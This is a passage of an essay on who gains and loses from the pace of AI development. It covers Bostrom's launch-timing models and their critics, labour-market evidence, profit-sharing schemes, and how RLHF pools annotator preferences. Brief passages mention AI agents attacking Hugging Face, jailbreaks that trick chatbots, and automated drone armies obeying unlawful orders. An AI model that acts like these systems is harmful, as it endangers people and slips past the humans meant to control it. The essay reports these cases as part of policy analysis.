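Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit evaluators who can see a great deal. But Landemore and Tang object that the companies engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds they apply, so their reports can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. If an American evaluator certified that an American company was keeping to the agreed pace, for example, officials in Beijing would have no way to tell whether the report was honest or just served American interests.

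Landemore and Tang think assurance needs both verification and a witness all sides find credible. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. In *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) had already argued for a global assembly as a counterweight, and noted that organisers were setting one up with an initial focus on climate.

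People chosen by lot have no company or arms control career to protect, which makes them harder to suspect of self-interest than most experts. But they couldn't find a hidden training run themselves. They would depend on inspectors, and a government that distrusted the inspectors would have little reason to trust the assembly. In the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union relied on their own satellites and later sent inspectors to each other's missile sites. Any pacing agreement between the United States and China would probably need something similar, with each country's experts inspecting the other's data centres.

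An assembly could do more once the facts were established. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* suggests that assemblies could set limits in advance for officials who have to act fast, and review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Suppose inspectors found that a company had exceeded its limit by 5 per cent, and the company blamed a faulty meter. Instrument readings can't settle whether that is a good excuse, and either government's verdict would look biased. An assembly's verdict might persuade the public in both countries, making it easier for each government to stay in the agreement. For that to work, members from China would have to be free to say openly that China had cheated, and nobody could guarantee them that freedom today.

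## Working out who gains and who loses

The United States and China could honor a pacing agreement and still choose a pace that suits some people much better than others. A slower pace might give an office worker time to retrain but bring a cure too late for a cancer patient. Formal arguments about the right pace often leave out such differences by using a *single-planner model*, which treats all of society as one decision-maker with one set of interests. The planner averages everyone's gains and losses and picks the date with the best result.

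### Superintelligence as risky surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped to make AI risk a serious subject, surprised many readers in February 2026 with a model of this kind that often favours speed. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to heart surgery rather than Russian roulette. Someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe, but a patient with severe heart disease who refuses surgery will die. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that shared human goals could cure most of what kills them. He takes a *person-affecting* view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist.

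His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left, because world life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Suppose that after a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 per cent of such people die each year, so people would live another 1,400 years or so on average (1/0.0007). If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it gives people an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years. That is more than the 40 years they have without it whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

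The limit depends heavily on how much life success would add. If it added only 20 years, launching would raise life expectancy when (1 − x) × 60 is more than 40, so the risk would have to be below 33 per cent.

### How long a planner would wait

Bostrom's next model lets the planner wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and r the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. Waiting longer makes the launch safer, but some people die of ordinary causes in the meantime. The two effects balance when the remaining risk is (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), so the planner should launch once the risk is that low.

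If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The case for an early launch is stronger when progress on safety is either very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon done.

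The assumption of a constant death rate makes short delays look more harmful than they are. In the model, 2.5 per cent of people die each year. The real figure is about 0.8 per cent of the world's population, since 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year. Even if a superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, a one-year delay would save lives on balance if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. Someone could therefore accept the surgery analogy completely and still support the September call if they thought researchers would use the extra year or two well.

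In Bostrom's later models, giving less weight to years in the distant future usually favours a later launch, and so does assuming that people value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. Assuming that life after the launch would be much better favours an earlier one. He also separates the years before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists from the period between building it and deploying it widely. Researchers could learn a lot in the second period because they would have the actual system to test. The best plan in these models is therefore often to build AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

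Unlike a planner, a company with rivals can't pause whenever it likes. Bostrom notes that a leading developer could use up its lead on extra precautions, but he puts current leads at a few months.

### Why the old and the sick might want an earlier date

Bostrom recognises that the best launch date differs from person to person. People who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one.

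His formula shows how much the best delay can differ between two people. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a fifth each year. For someone who expects to live another 8 years, the best delay is 1.5 years, with a 36 per cent risk at launch. For someone who expects to live another 60 years, it is 9 years, with a 7 per cent risk. Neither is mistaken, and more research on AI safety would not make them agree.

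Many economists and philosophers give extra weight to people who are worse off, a position called *prioritarianism*. Bostrom argues that this usually favours an earlier date. People in poor countries are younger on average than people in rich countries, but still have fewer years left. If a life of about 70 years counts as complete, however, the young have most to lose from a disaster, and the best date is significantly later. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people tire of the illnesses of old age rather than of life itself. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

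He also mentions that the choice of decision-makers could affect the launch date. If the people who control the launch are never very old or very sick, each new group may have good personal reasons to wait a few more decades, and the launch may never come. The people who run frontier companies today have the opposite incentive, since they stand to gain money and fame from going first.

### When only one person in ten gains

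The argument that the poor should want an early date assumes they would get the treatments. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, and that people who take part in a successful launch might profit disproportionately, but he leaves these questions outside the scope of his paper.

Suppose that only 10 per cent of people get the 1,400 years and everyone else still has 40. A successful launch would then give people an average of 176 years (0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40). Launching raises the average as long as the risk of disaster is below 77 per cent (1 − 40/176). But the other 90 per cent of people would gain nothing from success and would die in a disaster, so for them any risk above zero is too high.

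| Extra years after success | Limit if everyone gains | Limit for the average if 10% gain | Limit for the other 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,360 | 97% | 77% | 0% |
| 20 | 33% | 5% | 0% |

If the risk were 50 per cent, launching would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 88, but life expectancy would fall from 40 years to 20 for nine people in ten. If each person had one vote, people would reject the launch by nine to one. They would approve it if votes were weighted by how much each person stood to gain or lose, because each winner expects to gain 660 years and each loser expects to lose 20.

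Giving extra weight to the worse off can also be a reason for delay. If the poor are mostly among the 90 per cent, a prioritarian should want a later launch, or a guarantee of access first.

New treatments often start out expensive. Congdon reports in *The Ethics of Extending Life* that high costs and unequal access could largely limit today's longevity medicine to wealthy, well-educated people. But prices can fall. A year of combination drugs for HIV cost more than $10,000 per patient in 2000, and within about a decade generic versions cost less than $200. Many people in Africa died waiting for the drugs, but millions later got them.

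The formula gives very different results for late access and no access. If the 90 per cent got the treatments 20 years after everyone else, about 40 per cent of them would die before receiving them, at the model's death rate. The group as a whole could still expect about 865 years on average, and launching would raise their life expectancy at any risk below 95 per cent. If the treatments added only 20 years, the limit would be 23 per cent. The illustration is therefore a strong objection to launching without any plan for access, but a much weaker one if the treatments would eventually become cheap everywhere.

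### Whether the patient has agreed to the operation

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. In *Full speed ahead!*, he argues that anyone planning to launch superintelligence should first get the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of extinction in exchange for living to 1,000. He cites no survey for this, but it is consistent with the polls in which Americans put safety first.

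The surgery analogy suggests requiring consent, because surgeons need a patient's permission however good the odds are. But a majority can consent to a risk on behalf of people who get nothing in return. Häggström's rule would have prevented the launch when the treatments reached 10 per cent of people. If they reached 90 per cent, the vote could favour the launch and the rule would not prevent it, even though the excluded tenth would face the same risk.

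He also objects that Bostrom measures only people's own well-being, when many people care about what happens after they die. Bostrom does consider care for others, but he thinks its effects roughly cancel out, because a grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake while they may want an earlier one for hers. His argument leaves out anyone who simply wants humanity to continue.

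Another difficulty is that Bostrom, in a footnote, lets x stand for the share of people who die as well as the chance that everyone dies. Under the simple model, a 97 per cent chance of extinction is therefore as good as a plan that is certain to kill 97 per cent of people and gives the rest very long lives. Hardly anyone would accept that plan. Bostrom has replied that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting a technology develop, and that many people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance.

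Bostrom replies that the 97 per cent figure shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy in the simple model, and isn't a recommendation to accept such a risk. He says he added the later models because the first one leaves out important factors. He also writes in the paper that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Häggström anticipated this defence and calls it a way of avoiding responsibility, since Bostrom chose to publish this analysis first and consider future generations later.

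Bostrom is right that people shouldn't quote the 97 per cent as a policy, and it's normal for a philosopher to work out what one moral view implies. But his later models don't answer the objection about access, because they still assume that everybody receives the same benefit. They change how much the planner values extra years and how long it waits. His section on distribution covers differences in how much people need a successful launch, but not in what they would get from one.

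### Growth weighed against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones had built a planner model around income a few years earlier. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction for each year of use. The planner should stop using AI when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, exceeds the growth rate divided by the risk, which here is ten. For an average American, a year of life is now worth about six years' consumption, and the figure rises as people get richer.

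How fast it rises depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people. Under one standard assumption, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, makes everyone 55 times richer and accepts a one in three chance of extinction. Under another, in which extra money loses value faster, the planner stops after four and a half years and accepts a 4 per cent chance. In a second version of the model, AI also halves death rates, and the acceptable risk rises to between 25 and 30 per cent, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does.

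Jones points out that rich and poor people would choose differently. Suppose the risk of extinction is 2 per cent a year and the benefit of extra money shrinks at the faster rate as people get richer. By his formulas, a planner for people with average American consumption would never switch the AI on. A planner for people who consume half as much would run it for about five years and accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction. This again assumes that everyone's income grows at the same rate.

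### Owners, workers and the evidence on jobs

People who own shares in AI companies and people who live on wages are unlikely to gain equally. Suppose workers receive 60 per cent of a national income of 100. If AI doubles that income but cuts the workers' share to 25 per cent, they get 50 instead of 60, while owners get 150 instead of 40. With income doubled, workers lose whenever their share falls below 30 per cent.

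A falling share isn't inevitable. In the AI Frontiers article *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, Benjamin Jones (2026) describes how the payments company Block cut its staff from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000 and gave AI as the reason. But he points out that farm machinery replaced most of the jobs in the economy and workers still prospered. He also notes that computers do a vast number of tasks so cheaply that households spend little on them and far more on housing, health care and restaurant meals. If AI makes some services almost free, people may spend the savings on things that still need human work. How well workers do depends on whether enough such things remain.

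The best recent American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used its records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses. Employment in their sample had grown by about 6 per cent since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

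Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap had been 15 per cent a year earlier. Older workers had no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in jobs where AI tends to do the work itself instead of helping a person do it.

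In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the gap exists because AI is good at knowledge that people have written down, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and worse at what people learn from years of practice. They stress that they haven't shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they take education into account, it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. But the gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology companies.

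AI probably caused at least part of the gap, since neither interest rates nor remote work would explain why young people fell behind mainly in jobs that AI automates. The evidence suggests that a fast pace first hurts people at the start of their careers, though it doesn't support the claim that AI has already made workers in general poorer. In Bostrom's model, people at this stage would also prefer a later launch because they have so many years left.

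### People abroad and people not yet born

When an American company's AI replaces a call-centre worker in Manila, the profit goes mainly to the company's shareholders and the tax on it mainly to the US Treasury. The Philippine government loses the worker's income tax and has one more unemployed person to support. But people in countries with few doctors or teachers could gain more from cheap AI than Americans, which may be one reason Claude users in poorer countries were so optimistic.

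The gains from AI may take longer to reach people in poor countries than the dangers. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will speed up greatly only after AI has automated the vast majority of the steps in production, because the remaining slow steps hold up the rest. Damage can come much sooner, since an attacker needs to disrupt only one essential system, such as the financial system. A country with unreliable electricity and few clinics has more slow steps to overcome, but its banks are no safer from hackers. The delay in gains also weakens Bostrom's argument about the old, who might face the risks of an early launch and die before the treatments arrive.

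Future people would usually want a longer wait than anyone alive today. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, Bostrom's planner launches after 8.8 years, when the risk is 32 per cent. Waiting another 50 years would reduce the risk to about 2.5 per cent, but by then more than three quarters of the people alive today would have died, at the model's death rate. Those deaths would not harm future generations, whereas a disaster would prevent them from existing. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile for the sake of future generations if the delays made extinction less likely.

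Concern for future generations can also justify taking more risk. In Jones's model, a planner who gives them more weight accepts less risk if AI brings only wealth, but may accept a risk of more than 90 per cent if AI also halves death rates, because every later generation would live twice as long. This assumes the choice is between using AI now and never using it. If researchers could make AI safe first, later generations would get the longer lives without the risk.

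### Bargaining power when employers no longer need people

Workers have often won a share of economic growth because factory owners needed their labor, generals needed them to fight and governments needed their taxes. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence on people helps keep economies and governments in line with human interests, and that AI could end it without rebelling.

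In their argument, many small steps reinforce one another. A company replaces staff with AI because AI is cheaper, and its competitors have to follow. Income tax then brings in less, so the government relies more on taxes from AI companies. Those companies gain influence over the rules, while officials have less to fear from a strike or a fall in ordinary people's incomes. Each decision makes sense to the people who make it, but companies and the government come to need the public less and less. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* similarly argues that AI which replaces labour would reduce society's incentives to care about people and entrench those who already hold power. Capital here includes factories and data centres as well as money.

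People can have political influence without doing paid work. Most pensioners have no job, yet democratic governments take great care not to offend them, because they vote. People who lost their jobs to AI would also keep their votes, and they would have more time to use them.

But votes protect people only while those in power obey election results. Today a leader who wanted to ignore an election would need the help of soldiers, police officers and officials, many of whom might refuse. Amodei warned in June that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained people would be more likely to reject. The pensioners' example is therefore less reassuring if AI does the policing as well as most of the office work.

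Job losses might also make the public more powerful for a while. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* hypothesizes that a real political backlash will come if American unemployment rises by about two percentage points and people clearly blame AI. But if employers go on hiring fewer young people instead of dismissing staff, unemployment may rise too slowly to cause that backlash. Graduates who never got a job also have no employer to strike against and usually no union.

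Employers may also keep needing people for a long time, if Charles Jones is right about the slow steps. In the payroll data, they still needed almost as many people in the most exposed jobs as in others. So Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible future, not the present. Their argument is still a reason for the public to bargain early, while employers, armies and tax offices depend on people. A slower pace would give them more time to do that.

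### Who could enforce a promise to share

People who expect to gain nothing from AI might accept some risk in return for a share. In the illustration where one person in ten gains, a launch with a 10 per cent risk lowers the others' life expectancy by four years. They would break even if success brought each of them about 4.4 extra years, a small fraction of the winners' 1,360. But they would take the risk first and receive the benefit later, from companies or governments that might by then be far more powerful.

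| Scheme | Who pays | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | AI companies with enormous profits | Courts, if the contract gives somebody the right to sue |
| Basic income from taxes | AI companies or investors | The national tax authority |
| Universal capital accounts | Whoever funds the accounts | Each account holder, through the courts |
| International fund | Rich governments | Nobody, beyond diplomatic pressure |

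A *windfall clause* is a company's promise to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, who proposed the idea in 2020, suggested thresholds such as 1 per cent of the world's output, which is now more than $1 trillion a year. Signing costs a company little because it will probably never have to pay, and the money could go to people in any country. But a company that did have to pay could afford excellent lawyers, and it might be able to move the profits to a subsidiary that never signed. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* also argues that social contracts offered by AI companies are not credible and have no coalition to enforce them. It recommends that companies publish data on how AI is changing work, so that the people affected can negotiate for themselves.

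Taxes are easier to enforce, because states already have inspectors and penalties. Amodei suggests starting with measures such as wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paid job. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he would consider a basic income funded by taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines responses to several possible futures, including changes to how capital is taxed and owned. It treats the size and timing of AI's effects as highly uncertain, which favours taxes that rise automatically with profits over a fixed sum set today. A later legislature could still repeal the tax or cut the payments.

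Amodei also mentions *universal capital accounts*, in which each person would own investments that could grow along with AI companies. Alaska's experience suggests why personal ownership matters. The state invests part of its oil revenue in a fund and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut because residents had no automatic right to the money. A government would find it harder to take shares out of an account in somebody's name, though it could still tax them. The accounts would also be cheaper to set up before AI companies' shares rose.

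Neither taxes nor national accounts would help the call-centre worker in Manila. An international fund could, but rich countries have a poor record of keeping promises of aid. In 1970 the United Nations set them a target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income, and most have never reached it.

Countries without a frontier company can collect some money by taxing the AI services their residents buy. Kenya began taxing foreign companies' digital services in 2021, and it can enforce such a tax because those companies want Kenyan customers. The United States has threatened tariffs against countries that impose such taxes on American technology companies, so Kenya would probably keep more of the money if the whole African Union adopted the same tax.

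## Checking what technical work on AI design leaves out

Engineers affect who benefits from AI when they decide what a model should learn to do and whose judgement it should learn from, long before taxes and shares divide the gains from the finished system. Critics say technical researchers make these decisions without treating them as political.

That charge combines three claims, and any of them could be true without the others:

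- Technical papers leave out political questions, such as who decides and who loses.
- Researchers assume one user, or one humanity, with a single set of values.
- Treating AI as a technical problem gives more power to the people who build it.

### Counting what papers mention

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examines 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, half of them a decade older than the rest and the newest from 2019. Of these, 68 mentioned no need in society that the work might serve, and only four made a rigorous case for one. Two mentioned possible harms. Almost all stressed performance, and none mentioned justice or autonomy. In 2020, one of the two conferences began asking authors to discuss the wider effects of their work, so newer papers may do better.

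Those papers were about machine learning in general. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed safety papers found by November 2023 and sorted the risks into eight types. None of the eight is about who controls AI or who gains from it, though safety researchers might be expected to say more about society because their subject is preventing harm. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy data and outliers. Other types included attacks on models, poor monitoring and unsafe exploration by systems that learn through trial and error.

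The selection rules partly explain this. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded papers that didn't give the need for safe algorithms as a motive, and a paper on whether Kenyans should have a say over American training runs would probably have failed that test. They also had a different aim, to show that safety research covers much more than human extinction, and their sample supports that well.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers and 6 per cent of the universities' dealt with high-stakes problems that arise once people use a model, such as misinformation, persuasion or medical errors. The study searched titles and abstracts for keywords, so it could have missed some discussion in the body of the papers. Companies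 also don't publish some of their findings, so they may know more about these problems than their papers show.

In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) narrowed 37,260 abstracts on language technology to 281 papers about making AI behave in socially desirable ways. Working from titles and abstracts, annotators labelled the behaviour each paper was aiming for, and the label they used most often was "underspecified". Dönmez and Falenska also read some of the papers more closely and found that authors often failed to define whose judgement counted.

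For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read 94 alignment papers in full. They report that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, and that 91 per cent named no particular group whose values a model should follow. The sample favours training with human feedback, because they started from four influential papers, mostly on that method, and collected highly cited work that referred to those four.

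The 91 per cent figure is also less precise than it looks. Pairs of readers agreed about 80 per cent of the time on whether a paper specified whose values it meant. When nearly every answer is "no", people can agree that often largely by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even if the readers had wrongly answered "no" for a fifth of all the papers, about 70 per cent would still not specify whose values they meant.

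### Whether engineers need to discuss politics

The counts support the claim that most technical papers leave out politics, at least in the samples researchers have read. That isn't necessarily a fault, since an engineer can design better brakes without discussing speed limits, as long as someone else is working on speed limits.

Some people were working on the political questions early. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, listed what policy should aim for under four headings:

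- *Efficiency* covers making safe progress quickly and avoiding failures of cooperation.
- *Allocation* is about who gets the wealth and power.
- *Population* concerns which minds come to exist, including digital ones, and how they fare.
- *Process* is about how well people make the decisions.

In discussing allocation, they imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She bears part of the risk if someone builds a superintelligence, so they argue that fairness entitles her to part of the gains. Their *Risk Compensation Principle* asks policymakers to consider paying people for exposure to a risk, because anyone it kills cannot be compensated afterwards.

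They also give a self-interested reason to spread power widely. Most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than take a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling none, not even their own. So as long as nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence, most people have a reason to agree that the winner shouldn't take all the power.

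So researchers who worried about superintelligence were discussing its politics ten years before the September call. But they did so in a policy paper, and one example doesn't show that the division of labour was working. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) counted publications and still found a "severe lack" of research into concrete AI policies. Much of the work on competition law, public consultation and international agreements relevant to the September call has appeared since then.

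Specialists also have to use one another's results. In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) sorted 6,442 papers from 12 conferences by keyword into *AI safety*, mainly about controlling capable systems, and *AI ethics*, mainly about fairness, accountability and present harms. They report that 83 per cent of collaborations were between authors in the same camp, and only 609 papers used the vocabulary of both. The camps do overlap somewhat, since 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers had a mixed record.

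Roytburg and Miller describe an argument from each side that helps keep the fields apart. Some ethics researchers think worrying about speculative catastrophes takes money and attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Some engineers complain that they can't build "justice" or "inclusivity" into a model without a more exact specification.

The complaint about speculation is weaker than it was before AI agents attacked Hugging Face, but it persists because safety and ethics still compete for research money. The engineers have a point about broad words like justice, but their case is weaker when the question is whose preferences to train on, because they settle that question by building the software, whether or not they discuss it.

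### Training on pooled preferences

Companies train chatbots partly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The company pools these choices to train a *reward model*, which scores answers, and then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well.

Suppose 60 of 100 annotators rank three answers to a prompt A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to both B and C, but the reward model can still give B the highest score.

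To see why, give the answers positive strengths a, b and c. The usual reward model assumes that the share of people who prefer A to B is a/(a + b), and likewise for the other pairs. Training looks for the strengths that best fit the recorded choices. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the best fit makes each answer's predicted total of wins equal its actual total:

| | Share who prefer it to A | Share who prefer it to B | Share who prefer it to C | Total |
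|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

The strengths are about 3.46 for A, 4.69 for B and 1 for C. The model therefore predicts that 58 per cent of people prefer B to A, although only 40 per cent do. B is rated higher than A because it beats C every time.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that this holds generally. With unlimited data and evenly sampled pairs, pooled training ranks answers by *Borda count*, which gives two points for a first choice and one for a second. Here B gets 140 points, A gets 120 and C gets 40. For A to rank first, the group that prefers it would have to make up more than two thirds of the annotators.

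Everyone ranks B first or second, while 40 people rank A last, so anyone who likes compromise may prefer the Borda result. But a company that uses this method has chosen between the two groups, perhaps without noticing.

C changes the result although nobody ranks it first, as the ban did in the vote on racing and pacing. Whoever decides which answers to compare can therefore influence which group prevails, and so can annotators who lie. If the 60 pretended to prefer C to B, A would win with 120 points, ahead of C with 100 and B with 80.

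Pooling can also hide how much an answer matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Suppose 80 well-off students each lose one point of convenience when they hear about the grant, and 20 poorer students each gain 50 points of benefit. Mentioning it produces a total gain of 1,000 points and a loss of 80, but the students would vote 80 to 20 against mentioning it.

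More annotators wouldn't solve this, because a choice between two answers doesn't record how much the difference matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that uses only such choices can always recover the average benefit. A company that wanted to weight people in proportion to their stakes, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey recommend, would have to collect other information.

Other rules treat the 60 and the 40 differently:

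| Rule | Answer the chatbot gives |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | A |
| Borda count | B |
| Avoid anyone's last choice where possible | B |
| Follow one annotator chosen at random | A with a 60% chance, B with a 40% chance |
| Personalise the answer | A for the 60, B for the 40 |

Researchers are now studying such rules. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) analyses which of them give people no reason to lie, with the random annotator as its main example. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that adding near copies of an answer can change the winner under Borda count. Researchers disagree about how badly the standard method performs. A paper cited in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls it "a Decent Utilitarian Aligner" in its title.

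The Borda result also has an exception. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Xiao and colleagues showed that RLHF respects majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. But the recorded majority for each pair is then one person's choice, so the outcome depends on who happened to label which pair.

The claim that researchers assume everyone has the same values is too strong, because many of them study disagreement. But it describes the standard training method fairly well, since that method gives each answer a single score, with no record of who disagreed or why. Personalised answers would avoid this problem for many everyday questions, but not for the question of how fast AI should be developed.

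### Getting control to work first

Many alignment researchers reply that they first have to solve a more basic problem, which is getting a system to follow instructions reliably. If nobody can do that, it hardly matters whether the instructions come from a parliament or a chief executive. Smart and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by OpenAI researchers, who wrote that there was "No need to solve human values" before making an AI researcher safe enough to avoid catastrophe.

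This reply is strong for failures that almost everyone wants to avoid. No company, government or public has said it wanted AI agents to break into Hugging Face. People who disagree about taxes, religion and the right pace for AI can all benefit from research that prevents similar attacks.

When control works, the people who already run the system will be the first to use it. If a frontier company solved the control problem tomorrow, its models would do what its managers wanted, within the law. That is a reason to settle who may give the instructions while the research is still going on, not to stop the research, since a system that nobody controls can't serve the public either.

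Some researchers go further and say their methods are neutral. In 2018 Jan Leike and colleagues described an approach to learning from feedback as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", provided they could supply enough feedback. But as the example with 60 and 40 annotators shows, more feedback makes a pooled reward model follow Borda count more exactly, and somebody still has to decide whether Borda count is the right rule.

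Work on disagreement can also make models safer. Siththaranjan and colleagues built reward models that give each answer a range of scores, which is wider where the feedback conflicts. They tested these on data that mixed ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25 per cent of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. A cautious version, which used the low end of each answer's range, did so for 13 per cent. It was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers to ordinary prompts, at 66 per cent compared with 68.

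That experiment shows that researchers can sometimes start work on conflicting values before they finish the work on control. But the conflict was between two goals, not two groups of people, so the result doesn't show that the method would treat minorities fairly.

### Who writes the value documents

Companies also train models on documents that describe how the models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. Company staff write these documents with some outside advice and make the final decisions about the content.

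OpenAI and Anthropic have both thought about conflicting interests, and both have put themselves first. OpenAI puts its own most basic rules above the instructions of developers who build products on its models, and puts those developers above users. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude is meant to give the most trust to Anthropic, then to businesses that use Claude in their products, and then to users. Anthropic does ask Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even Anthropic, which is a real limit on the company, though one it could remove.

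The documents shape models, but so do annotators' choices. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, it hired about 40 contractors to write and rate answers. Its researchers wrote in 2022 that they had aligned the model to the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers", not to any broader notion of human values. This statement is clearer than most of those in the papers that Smart and colleagues read.

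One company's choices can spread to others' work. Smart and colleagues found that many papers relied on Anthropic's formula of "helpful, honest and harmless", or on the data it had collected to train for those traits. They also found researchers replacing human annotators with AI models, because people are slow, expensive and inconsistent. The annotating model then passes on values from its own training, and it becomes harder to tell whose values they were.

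Having few authors isn't a problem in itself, since somebody has to write a first draft. Fifty-five delegates attended the convention that drafted the US Constitution, but it took effect only after conventions in nine states had ratified it. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI has comparable power to reject their documents.

Customers can go to another company, and large ones could ask for different rules, but they don't always use that power. Smart and colleagues report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models for access to its archives because the company claimed its constitutional method was value-aligned, a claim nobody had independently evaluated. A parliament is better placed than most customers to write its own requirements. People affected by a model who don't buy it have even less influence over its rules.

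### AI as the outcome of a political process

The most serious claim is that technical language itself shifts power to the builders. A philosophical argument in *Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) supports this. Researchers often give language models moral dilemmas, such as whether to drop a cinder block on a teenager's head to prevent a deadly explosion, and compare the answers with people's. Dai argues that this treats ethics as a kind of knowledge, as if enough data would eventually produce a perfectly ethical machine. But there is no perfectly ethical person for engineers to copy, and Dai doesn't think a model can be morally responsible when it does wrong.

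Dai prefers to treat a model's behaviour as the outcome of a political process, in which people have conflicting aims that all deserve respect. We could then ask whether the people who shaped the model had the right to do so, and whether they chose well. In the Pell Grant example, someone who asks only whether the chatbot is ethical might recommend more training data. Someone who asks about the process would want to know why so few poorer students gave feedback, and whether poorer students could object to the result.

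Part of Dai's case is that AI systems lack the control over their actions that moral responsibility requires. This was easier to accept in 2024 than it is now that agents carry out long tasks on their own. But even if a future model were responsible for what it did, people would still have chosen its training, its owner and its uses, so the case for examining those choices would still hold.

In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that many debates about AI are *decoys*, which draw attention away from the companies and investors who are gaining control of chips, data centres, energy and money. They describe five such debates: what AI really is, whether it is inevitable, what it will disrupt, whether it is safe and how to regulate it. The people who start these debates needn't intend to mislead anyone.

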